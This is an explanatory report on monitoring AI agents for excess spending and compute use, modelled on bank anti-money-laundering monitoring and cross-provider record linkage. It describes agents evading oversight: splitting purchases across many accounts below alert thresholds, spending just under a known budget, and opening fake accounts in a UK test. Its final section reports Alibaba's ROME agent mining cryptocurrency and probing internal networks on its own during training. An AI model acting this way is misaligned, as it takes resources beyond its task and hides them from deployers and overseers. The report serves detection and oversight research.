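A payment company or cloud provider with millions of customers can't have staff read every record, so software has to pick out the few a person should look at. Banks have long done this to catch money laundering. Other firms could adapt the banks' transaction monitoring for AI agents, and its results suggest how well that might work.

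### From a transaction to a report

A bank first sorts its customers by risk, using their KYC information, past transactions and the countries they deal with. It then sets tighter limits for high-risk customers and looser ones for low-risk customers, according to the *AML Transaction Monitoring Guide* from Fraudio, which sells monitoring software.

The software then applies rules for known laundering methods. A rule might flag three cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 in one week, because criminals split deposits (structuring) to stay under the $10,000 limit that triggers an automatic report. Such a rule is easy to explain to a regulator, but it catches only the pattern its author anticipated.

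Statistical models work alongside the rules, comparing an account with its own past and with a peer group of similar customers. A simple version of the comparison is

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is this month's spending, $\mu$ is the usual amount and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much spending normally varies. Suppose the invoice company usually spends $150 a month on cloud services, with a standard deviation of $30, and now spends $330. Against its own history, $z$ is 6, which is extremely unusual. If similar companies average $400 with a standard deviation of $200, $z$ against the peer group is -0.35, which is ordinary. A bank needs both comparisons. A company that has overspent since it opened its account looks normal by its own history, and only the peer group would reveal the excess.

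An unusual result produces an alert. The software groups related alerts into a case, and an analyst reviews it alongside the customer's KYC file and any information about the other parties. Most alerts are false positives, caused by innocent activity. The analyst may ask the customer what a payment was for. American regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may do this if they don't reveal whether they have filed a report, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains.

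If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. The SAR goes into a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search, but it is not a finding that anyone committed a crime. Banks also file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nobody suspects anything.

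### How many alerts lead anywhere

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million SARs three years earlier. It doesn't count alerts. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a software vendor's guide, cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group in which 2% to 4% of alerts were serious enough to become SARs. If that share held everywhere, 4.8 million SARs would imply 120 to 240 million alerts a year. The true number could be quite different, because one SAR may cover several alerts and some SARs start with an employee's suspicion.

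Reviewing alerts takes a lot of staff. Facctum, another vendor, says large institutions get 10,000 or more alerts a day and that each takes 20 to 60 minutes to review, but it doesn't name its sources. At 10,000 alerts a day, one bank would need roughly 420 to 1,250 analysts working eight-hour days. In the *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026) from WorkFusion, also a vendor, 94% of banks named high manual workloads as their main operating challenge in this area.

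The reports are slow to produce. FinCEN estimated that a SAR takes a bank 1.98 hours, but 15 of the largest American banks put the figure at 21.41 hours in the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024). The institute lobbies for banks, so it has an interest in a high figure. It also counted time spent reviewing reports and overseeing the process, which may explain much of the gap.

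Banks have good reason to tolerate so many false positives. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 on firms that broke the reporting laws, while an unnecessary alert takes up only staff time. As a result, according to the consulting firm EY, banks keep adding rules when regulators issue guidance and tightening thresholds when auditors find faults, until investigators spend most of their time clearing queues of alerts.

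Investigators use only a small share of the reports, though the published figures measure different things. The Bank Policy Institute found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of some 640,000 SARs from 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement had accessed about 5.4% of CTRs filed from 2014 through 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, gives a figure of less than 6% for SARs and CTRs combined.

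Few investigations seem to start with a filing from a bank or other reporting business. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, traced 11.7% of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025 to such a filing. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the division opened 2,631 cases, which would mean about 308 began with a filing, including 275 with a suspicious activity report (SAR). That is one case for about every 17,000 SARs, although the IRS is only one of the agencies that use them.

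Reports are much more common in cases that are already open. In 88.6% of the cases the division opened, at least one filing concerned the main suspect. Anthony, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and wants to abolish the reporting law, concludes that the reports help mainly after someone has noticed a crime. In FinCEN's user survey, however, 86% of respondents said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. If Anthony is right, records of agents' purchases might also be more useful for reconstructing an incident than for discovering one.

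The money recovered is small compared with the cost. Anthony cites an industry estimate that compliance costs financial institutions $59 billion a year. For fiscal years 2023 to 2025, FinCEN reports averages of $799 million seized and $454 million forfeited in IRS prosecutions where a filing concerned the main suspect. The amount seized is about 1.4% of the estimated cost, and the filings did not necessarily lead to the seizures. The comparison leaves out other agencies' cases and any laundering that the system deterred.

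A smaller FinCEN programme does better by acting quickly on thefts that victims have already noticed. Of the $362.6 million reported to it in fiscal 2025, foreign and domestic partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

### American reforms

American regulators have been trying to reduce low-value work since late 2025. That October, they clarified that banks need not review a customer again after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks also don't have to file a SAR merely because a series of transactions from the same source falls just below $10,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators address ‘pain points’ in suspicious activity reporting* (2025).

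The largest change is still a proposal. FinCEN (2026) published a draft rule in April that would rewrite the requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes. Banks could move staff more freely from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and examiners would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank. Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July with a version that would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

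The FinCEN rule would take effect 12 months after its final version is published, according to the consulting firm K2 Integrity (2026). It was still a proposal on 23 October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether the rule would produce smarter or weaker supervision.

The Treasury is also considering raising reporting thresholds and giving weight to how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The second idea would work poorly for monitoring agents, because a company that has been with its bank for twenty years may have only just started its first agent.

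The $10,000 threshold for cash has not changed since 1972, so inflation has pushed more ordinary transactions over it. A fixed dollar limit on an agent's cloud spending would instead become looser if computing kept getting cheaper, because the same sum would buy more machines each year.

### Three sample rules for agents

A firm could write similar rules for excess use. The three below assume that the deployer has stated its expected use, permitted suppliers and an end date.

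1. **Spending:** raise an alert when an agent's spending passes its expected use for the day or for the whole task.
2. **New accounts:** raise an alert when an agent opens an account with a supplier that isn't on the deployer's list, or a second account with one that is.
3. **Capacity kept after the task:** raise an alert when a machine or a raised quota is still in place 24 hours after the task's end date.

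| Rule | Firm best placed to apply it | Example it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Card issuer | The DN42 agent's $6,531 bill | Padded estimates, free resources, purchases on another card |
| New accounts | Card issuer, at the first charge from a new supplier | A paid account with a second cloud provider | Free accounts, a second account with a familiar supplier, accounts paid for with an unknown wallet |
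| Kept capacity | Cloud provider | The invoice server that ran for ten extra days | Excess during the task, tasks with no end date, machines at another provider |

No single rule covers all three examples. The DN42 agent was still working when its deployer noticed the bill, so the kept-capacity rule would not have applied. The idle invoice server was prepaid and added nothing to the card statement, so the spending rule would have missed it.

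Each rule would also raise false alerts. Overruns are routine in AI budgets, an agent may open an account with a new supplier because the old one is out of stock, and forgotten machines are probably common. But the kept-capacity rule has the advantage that expected use is zero after the task ends, so padding the budget can't hide a leftover machine, although padding the end date can.

An agent may also know exactly what the limits are, whereas a launderer usually has to guess at a bank's internal thresholds. Under AP2, for instance, the agent presents the mandate that contains its budget, so an agent with a $168 budget could spend $167 on every job. A firm could respond by applying a second limit that the agent can't see, based on what similar jobs cost.

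### A million accounts and a hundred overreaching agents

Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a firm monitors a million agent accounts, of which 100 belong to agents that are overreaching, meaning that they take more than their tasks need in pursuit of something else. The rule flags 90% of these agents and 1% of the other 999,900. It therefore raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, and the chance that any given alert is true is

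$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%.$$

At Facctum's 20 to 60 minutes per alert, analysts would work for 37 to 112 hours to find each overreaching agent.

Banks use the term "false positive rate" differently, so their figures are hard to compare with this one. MemberCheck, a compliance software company, defines it as the share of alerts that analysts clear. By that definition, the agent rule has a false positive rate of 99.1%, although it flags only 1% of innocent accounts. MemberCheck considers a system badly calibrated if fewer than 1% of its alerts become reports. Even if analysts made no mistakes, only 0.9% of the agent rule's alerts would become reports.

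A stricter threshold would help somewhat. If it cut the share of innocent accounts flagged to 0.1% but caught only 60% of overreaching agents, it would produce 60 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. About 6% of alerts would then be true, but 40 overreaching agents would go undetected.

Requiring two signals looks far more effective. Suppose the firm raises an alert only if a second, independent and equally accurate signal also flags the account. The second signal flags 90% of the 90 true alerts, leaving 81, and 1% of the 9,999 false ones, leaving about 100. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are true, but the firm misses nine more agents.

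A payment alert and a cloud alert are not independent signals, though they are the obvious pair to use. When an agent rents a machine, the same purchase produces both the provisioning event and the charge. If the invoice company wins a large customer and processes five times as many invoices, its card spending and machine-hours rise together. Both alerts may also rely on the deployer's estimate of expected use, so an estimate that is too low would trigger both.

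The table shows how quickly this dependence erodes the benefit. For simplicity, it keeps the number of true alerts at 81.

| Share of the first signal's false alerts that the second also flags | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Nobody has published data on how often payment and cloud alerts for agents overlap. The overlap would be lower for signals with different causes, such as a refused payment to an unlisted supplier and a machine left running after the task. But an overreaching agent is also less likely to trigger both. An agent that only hoards prepaid machines would never cause a refused payment, so a firm that required both signals would miss it.

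A cloud alert can still rule out some errors in payment data. During the AWS billing fault of July 2026, some customers' estimated bills soared, and a check of provisioning events would have cleared those customers of suspicion.

Combining the signals also requires two firms to share information about a customer. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows financial institutions that register with FinCEN to do so when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 have registered, and about 65,480 SARs in fiscal 2025 (1.4% of the total) mentioned such sharing. FinCEN's list of institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes includes casinos and operators of credit card systems but not cloud providers, so a card issuer and a cloud provider would probably need another legal basis for sharing.

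All of these results assume that one account in 10,000 is overreaching. If the true figure were one in 100, the single rule would raise 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so almost half of its alerts would be true even without a second signal. The *SysAdmin* estimates of up to about 5% come from test tasks, and the rate among agents in ordinary use is unknown.

### Models trained on human customers

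Banks' statistical models are a further difficulty because they were trained on human behaviour. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write that traditional fraud models rely on human behaviour and "become ineffective" when agents start the payments. The note doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports a similar warning from two industry leaders that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer.

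The models may raise false alerts on agents' routine habits, such as the 3 a.m. purchases from cloud servers that Brodsky described. If the bank responds by ignoring those habits in known agents, it loses the clues it normally depends on. The models could also miss an agent that starts renting unnecessary machines, because it may keep the same hours, location and device as before.

Agents could have their own baselines, which would in some ways be easier to establish than human ones because a deployer can run an agent on the same job repeatedly. Ten trial runs of 100 invoices would cost the invoice company about $8 in model calls and show how much the agent's use varies. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend testing agentic payment systems in supervised environments before release, and these tests would be a good time to collect such data. An agent might still behave differently once it has a real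 budget.

Repeated runs are necessary because an agent can act differently on the same instruction. Davidovic and Tourpe note that financial firms typically use settings that reduce this variation but don't guarantee the same result every time. Random variation is manageable because it only increases $\sigma$, so a purchase has to be more extreme to stand out.

Sudden changes that affect many agents at once are harder to handle. Davidovic and Tourpe warn about correlated behaviour, in which agents built on similar models react in the same way at the same time. Suppose 50,000 accounts use one model for invoices, and a new version reads every page twice. All the accounts double their model calls, which may raise alerts when each is compared with its own history, but none would stand out in a peer comparison. If the new version instead tended to rent a machine it didn't need, the peer comparison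 would miss 50,000 cases of real excess. A firm that recorded which model version each agent used could at least recognise the common cause.

An estimate based on the task avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on past behaviour. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a proposal by Johnny Ayers, chief executive of the identity company Socure, that includes continuously monitoring an agent against "approved parameters". The invoice agent's budget, permitted suppliers and end date could serve as such parameters from its first day. Davidovic and Tourpe also want policymakers to arrange automated alerts for abnormal agent behaviour, but they don't define "abnormal", which is the hard part of writing such an alert.

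### Where the comparison with laundering fails

The law defines money laundering, and courts decide whether particular people committed it. In fiscal 2025, 2,795 FBI suspects linked to banks' reports were convicted. Banks learn what laundering looks like from cases like these and from the patterns FinCEN finds and publishes. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN released an analysis of investment scams based on 33,904 reports. Banks can use this material to write rules or train software. In a Chartis Research survey, more than 20% of institutions had AI fully in operation for money-laundering monitoring.

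Whether an agent has used excess resources depends on an estimate that the deployer wrote and may later revise. Excess use is not a crime in itself, and no court rules on it. If an agent spends three times the estimate, the deployer might be angry, or might be pleased that the job finished early. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree on whether the alert was correct.

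Firms also have very few known cases to learn from. What is known about the DN42 episode comes largely from one write-up, and the examples in *SysAdmin* come from simulations. With so few cases, a firm can't tell whether its rule catches 90% of overreaching agents or 9%. It could estimate the false positive rate by asking deployers about a sample of alerts, but it would not learn about the agents it missed. It could partly solve this by planting test agents that overreach on purpose and counting how many the rule flags, though real agents might overreach in ways the testers hadn't imagined.

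Banks also have trouble learning from results, even though money laundering has a legal definition and thousands of convictions. The GAO found that FinCEN receives limited data on how law enforcement agencies use suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. A bank may file a SAR and never learn whether it was useful. Cloud providers would start with even less feedback, because no agency collects reports of excess use by AI agents.

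A cloud provider can also question its customer more openly than a bank can. A bank must keep a SAR secret because the customer may be the criminal, so its analysts often have to work from records and careful questions. An agent's deployer is usually the one paying for the excess, so the provider can ask whether the deployer wanted the second server. A clear answer might take a minute, compared with the 21 hours that large banks report spending on a SAR. Ten thousand false alerts would be much less of a burden if an automatic message could settle most of them. This works only if the deployer reads the message and wants the agent to stay within its task. A deployer who had told the agent to gather as much computing power as possible would approve every purchase.

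## Linking purchases spread over many intermediaries

An alert on a single account covers only purchases made through that account. An agent can buy computing power through many accounts, cards and sellers, so each firm involved may see only a small customer whose activity looks normal. Detecting that the combined purchases are excessive requires record linkage, which means working out which accounts or transactions belong to the same party.

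### Fifty accounts below the threshold

Suppose an agent's task is expected to cost $5,000 a month, but the agent spends $40,000. It buys through 50 accounts, five at each of ten cloud providers, and each account spends $800 a month. Every provider raises an alert when a customer spends more than $1,000 a month.

| Records combined | Monthly spending | Above $1,000? | Ratio to expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
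| One account | $800 | No | 0.16 |
| Five accounts at one provider | $4,000 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Ten accounts at two providers | $8,000 | Yes | 1.6 |
| All 50 accounts | $40,000 | Yes | 8 |

No account triggers an alert on its own. A provider that recognises that its five accounts belong to one customer sees $4,000, four times the threshold, and raises an alert. But an analyst who compared that $4,000 with the stated $5,000 would probably close the case. At least two providers must combine their records to see any excess over $5,000, and all ten must do so to see its full size.

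Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for linking the accounts. At $700, all 50 accounts would trigger alerts, but so would every ordinary customer who spends between $700 and $1,000. The providers would have 50 separate alerts about $800 bills, each too small to justify much of an analyst's time.

If one card pays for all 50 accounts, its issuer can already see that $40,000 a month goes to ten cloud providers, though not what the money buys. If the agent uses cards from several issuers, each issuer sees only part of the total. An issuer may also be unable to identify the cloud providers if the agent buys through intermediaries.

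### Firms between buyer and seller

An intermediary is a firm that stands between buyer and seller. The table lists common kinds, along with sub-accounts, which have a similar effect but don't involve another firm.

| Arrangement | What becomes hard to see | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reseller, which buys capacity and sells it on | The cloud provider may see the reseller as its customer | The reseller |
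| Marketplace, which bills for many sellers' services | The card issuer may see only the marketplace's name | The marketplace |
| Payment facilitator, which takes card payments for many small sellers | A seller may receive a token instead of the card number, so it can't easily match two accounts | The facilitator |
| Virtual cards, which are many card numbers drawing on one account | Sellers see what look like unrelated cards | The card issuer |
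| Sub-accounts under one main cloud account | The card issuer sees one combined bill | The cloud provider and the main account holder |
| Reseller of access to AI models | The model vendor sees one very busy customer | The reseller |

Each of these firms may have run proper KYC checks on its direct customer. For example, the model vendor knows who the reseller is, but not that one agent accounts for a third of the reseller's calls.

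In every row, somebody else holds the missing information. An intermediary can see more of a buyer's purchases than any one seller can. Mao and colleagues describe an agent payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, in which a broker checks the buyer's credentials, submits the payment and keeps a record that both buyer and seller can query. If an agent bought from 20 sellers through the same broker, the broker would know the agent's total spending with them, while each seller would know only about its own sales.

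Long chains of intermediaries are harder to follow. If one reseller buys from another, an investigator has to ask each firm in turn, possibly in different countries, and one firm that kept poor records can end the search.

### Deliberate splitting and ordinary business

The 50 accounts could be structuring, with purchases split to stay under the threshold, or they could belong to a well-run company. Businesses use several clouds so that a fault at one doesn't stop their work, or because a particular chip is cheaper elsewhere. Many give each team its own account to track costs. A company with 50 agents would also have 50 accounts if it followed InfoQ's safety advice after the DN42 incident, which was to run each agent in a separate account.

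Delegation also spreads purchases over many accounts. An agent with a large batch of invoices to process might start ten sub-agents, each of which opens an account and rents a server. The sub-agents are not hiding anything, and each may not know what the others have bought.

The amounts are one clue to which explanation is right. Ordinary teams' bills vary, perhaps $90 for one and $3,100 for another, so 50 bills just under a limit would look odd. However, 50 identical machines running all month also produce identical bills.

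A change in the threshold would be more informative. If a provider announced that it would now review accounts at $700, an ordinary company would have no reason to react, so if spending on all 50 accounts dropped to $650 and several new accounts appeared, the most likely explanation would be that the buyer was staying under the limit. Account names also help, because a company that uses several accounts for convenience normally opens them under its own name and can list them when asked.

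Motive affects how a firm should respond, but not the size of the excess. If ten sub-agents each rent one unnecessary server, the deployer pays for all ten, whether or not anyone meant to conceal them.

### Working out which accounts belong together

Linking accounts is simple when the customer cooperates. A company that places 50 accounts under one main account has told the provider that they belong together. Otherwise, the provider has to infer the connection from details the accounts share, such as a payment card, device, billing address, IP address or the times when they were opened and used for purchases.

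The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969. For each detail $i$, the analyst estimates $m_i$, the chance that two accounts agree on it if they have the same owner, and $u_i$, the chance that they agree if they have different owners. If the details are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{same owner})}{P(\text{different owners})} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_i \frac{m_i}{u_i},$$

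where the prior odds are those for two accounts picked at random, and the product covers the details on which the two accounts agree.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, which make about 5 billion possible pairs. If one pair in a million has the same owner, there are about 5,000 true links to find. The figures below are invented to illustrate how some details are stronger evidence of a shared owner than others.

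| Detail both accounts share | Chance if same owner ($m$) | Chance if different owners ($u$) | $m/u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 50% | 1 in 10 million | 5,000,000 |
| Billing address | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Internet address | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 600 |
| Opening date | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 400 |

In this example, if two accounts share a card, the probability that they have the same owner rises from one in a million to about 83%. A shared internet address alone raises it only to 0.06%. Adding a shared opening date raises it to 19%, and adding a shared billing address raises it above 99.9%. Different cards only halve the odds of a common owner, because half of all same-owner pairs use different cards.

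The details are often not independent, so the method can give too high a probability. Companies in a shared office have the same billing address and probably the same internet connection. If everyone at an address uses one connection, a matching internet address adds no evidence beyond the matching billing address, and the 99.9% falls to about 71%.

Several of these clues are weaker for agents. Thousands of unrelated agents may run in the same data centre on the same software, so their internet addresses and devices look alike. If one unrelated pair in 20 shared an internet address, the ratio for a shared address would fall from 600 to 12. Timing is also less reliable when a model update changes many agents at once.

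Graph methods extend the comparison from pairs of accounts to groups. The analyst draws each account as a point and each likely match as a line, then treats each connected group as one party. This can link accounts that have nothing in common. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a billing address with C, then A and C join the same group.

One wrong link can therefore merge many customers. Suppose an accountant pays the cloud bills of 30 small clients with one card, and each client spends $300 a month. The graph would show a single customer spending $9,000, and the provider might wrongly suspend all 30 companies for excessive spending. Ling and colleagues faced the same risk when they linked x402 wallets by source of funds.

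Analysts can reduce wrong merges by ignoring details that very many accounts share, or by requiring two independent matches. They can also check whether a group depends on a single link. But stricter rules miss more true links. And because there are so many pairs of accounts, even a rule that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million would create about 5,000 false links at this provider, as many as there are true ones.

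### The fraudulent account networks of 2026

The closest public case in AI involves companies accused of copying a model, not an agent exceeding its task. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got around this through services that resell access to AI models.

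The figures are consistent with one another. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The total is about 16.55 million, an average of about 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. The invoice agent makes 9,000 calls in nine hours, so a limit on calls per account would have flagged the invoice company long before it flagged an average fraudulent account. Some accounts were much busier than average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges for each.

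Anthropic found the networks mostly by matching details across accounts, as record linkage does. It compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure. Accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account, but request metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

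When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. A simultaneous shift like this is useful evidence alongside other links, but many unrelated customers also try a new model on its first day. The timing of the campaign also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

In one case, a reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Linking those accounts correctly would identify the reseller, but the vendor would still have to separate one customer's requests from everyone else's, or it would blame all the reseller's customers for what one of them did. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, because the networks replaced each banned account with a new one.

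Anthropic could study the prompts, which payment companies and most cloud providers cannot do. A prompt asking for data analysis looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations of it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone tracing an agent's server rentals would have to rely on cards, addresses and timing.

Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence, but it gives no error rate for the accounts it linked. It also competes with the three companies, which had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

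### What sharing between institutions has achieved

Anthropic could find most of these links in its own records. Linking the 50-account agent's purchases would require ten providers to compare their records. The best evidence on how well such sharing works comes from banks.

In the United States, sharing information under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act is voluntary and gives institutions some legal protection. FinCEN's totals for fiscal 2025 work out to about nine suspicious activity reports mentioning such sharing per registered institution. That count leaves out exchanges that cleared a customer, so it understates how often banks share information. But an exchange generally begins with one institution's suspicion, so if no provider finds an $800 account suspicious, none has a reason to ask the others about it.

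Singapore has a more structured scheme called COSMIC. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed the platform with six large commercial banks and launched it in April 2024. Banks can use it to share information about a customer who shows several warning signs that pass set thresholds. The scheme is voluntary and covers three risks in commercial banking: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

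The most detailed results are in *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. In COSMIC's first year, banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, with a total value above S$1.6 billion (US$1.18 billion), and closed 1,152 suspicious accounts. Sharing led directly to the discovery of two suspicious networks, and MAS and the banks found several more through further checks.

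The average report therefore concerned about S$3.5 million, far more than any of the agent's bills. The results also count reports and closed accounts, not proven crimes, so they don't show how many of the 1,152 customers did anything wrong. As a safeguard, a bank should not end a customer relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist, according to a comment quoted by The Edge Singapore.

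FATF recommended extending COSMIC to more institutions and more kinds of crime. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS plans to do so within two years, while trying to protect legitimate customers' information and avoid shutting them out.

COSMIC would probably still miss the 50 accounts, because a bank could share information only about accounts that already showed warning signs. Pooling records before anyone is suspicious might catch them. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested this approach.

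The project created artificial payment data for 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries over two months. It then added laundering schemes, including "smurfing", in which criminals split money into small amounts that are hard to spot among other small payments. The researchers compared fixed rules with several machine-learning models, giving each method the records of one institution, one country, or all six countries. They also tried ways of combining data that protect customers' privacy.

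| Arrangement | Share of launderers found |
|---|---|
| Each institution alone, with fixed rules | Up to 25% |
| National pool, with privacy protection | About 60% |
| National pools that train one model together, with privacy protection | About 70% |
| Pool of all six countries, with privacy protection | About 75% |
| Pool of all six countries, without privacy protection | About 80% |

The best model in the unprotected pool was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as each account's own payments. Privacy-protected sharing also reduced false positives by 40% to 80% compared with fixed rules at separate institutions.

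Pooling explains only part of the rise from 25% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from better software, since machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. The artificial data was also unusually tidy, with the same format at every institution, no missing fields, and laundering patterns that stayed the same over time. Ten cloud providers would have different account records, product names and prices.

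Another project from the same hub, with the Bank of England, suggests a smaller benefit. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes Project Hertha, which tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find criminals. The operator sees payments between all the banks but has fewer details about each account. The project used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions.

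The operator alone found 39% of the illicit accounts, and the banks working separately found 44%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more, or about 49% of the total. The improvement was 26% for patterns that the models had not seen in training, and detection accuracy doubled for some complex schemes. Data that covers many banks in little detail therefore seems to work best as a supplement to each bank's more detailed data. The data left out business accounts, though, and businesses are likely to deploy many of the agents that buy computing power.

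Neither project shows how well pooling works on real customers. The hub plans real-world trials in a second phase of Aurora, according to a BIS Innovation Hub page from July 2025. MAS is also running a trial that combines data from five banks to detect scams (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Who could hold the joined view for agents

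No comparable scheme covers cloud purchases by agents. Ansari notes that each provider's usage and billing records cover only its own services and don't include computers that customers own. KYC checks have the same limitation, since a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others. Ansari considers the checks technically simple for a single provider and coordination between providers the difficult part.

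The deployer can link these purchases most easily because it can add up its own bills without showing them to anyone. A main account or a single company card makes this simpler still. But the deployer can count only the accounts it knows about, and a deployer that wants the extra computing power has no reason to report the purchases.

Card issuers and networks already see payments to many providers, so they would need little new data to calculate a customer's total spending. Like the payment system in Hertha, they see many transactions but little detail about each. Telling a provider that a customer spends $40,000 elsewhere would also disclose the customer's dealings with other companies, which most customers would not expect their bank to do.

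A clearing house run by cloud providers and model vendors would have better records. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, so a modest version exists for fraud. Regularly sharing customers' spending would be much more sensitive, because a provider that learned what its rivals' customers buy could set prices accordingly or target the largest customers with special offers. If the biggest providers designed the scheme, small ones might struggle to afford the systems it required. If one provider mistakenly merged a company's account with someone else's, a shared warning could also shut that company out of every major cloud.

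An independent body, perhaps a regulator, could reduce the competition problem by receiving the data and returning only alerts. But it would then hold a record of what many companies and individuals buy, which thieves and other parts of government would want.

Encryption could limit what such a body learns. Each provider might submit a coded customer identifier and a monthly total, and the body would reveal only those customers whose combined spending exceeded their declared expected use. Aurora's researchers tried to encrypt all the transaction data in a form that allows calculations without decoding it, but the encrypted data was too large to handle, so they instead encrypted identities and added random noise to the payment records. The project's report warns that encrypted identities are not anonymous, because someone with the key or the right outside information may be able to trace them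 to a person.

Coded identifiers also make linking harder. With ordinary coding, two records match only if the original details are identical, so "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" become two customers. The body can add up the 50 accounts without learning anything else if they all carry one company's tax number. But if they carry 50 different names, it also needs cards, devices, addresses and timing, each of which reveals more about the innocent customers in the pool.

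The deployer's consent would avoid some of these drawbacks. When a deployer sets up an agent, it could give the agent one identifier to use with every supplier and let those suppliers share spending totals for that identifier only. The invoice company might readily agree, because it would learn sooner about a server it didn't want. The arrangement would miss any account the agent opened without the identifier.

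## Accounts and computing power obtained without paying

Spending limits and pooled payment data can only catch an agent that buys something. An AI agent can also use free services, machines its deployer already pays for, or computing power that belongs to someone else. Four cases reported in 2025 and 2026 show which records remain when an agent buys nothing.

| Case | Who directed the taking | Record that exposed it | Time until someone noticed | Would payment data have shown it? |
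|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in training at Alibaba mined cryptocurrency | Nobody | Firewall alerts, then the agent's own logs | Not published | Barely |
| Agents in a UK government test opened fake accounts | Nobody, though the testers set the goal | An alert on outgoing network traffic | Up to three days | No |
| Thieves used a small company's access keys | The thieves | The company's card charge | About a day | Yes, on the victim's bill |
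| An agent searched for exposed AI models | Its operators | A decoy server's request log | At once on the decoy, unknown for real victims | Sometimes, on the victim's bill |

### Mining on machines the deployer already had

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Developers at Alibaba trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access.

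A firewall managed by Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of violations from servers used to train an AI agent. The traffic included probes of the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or a break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the agent's activity, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself.

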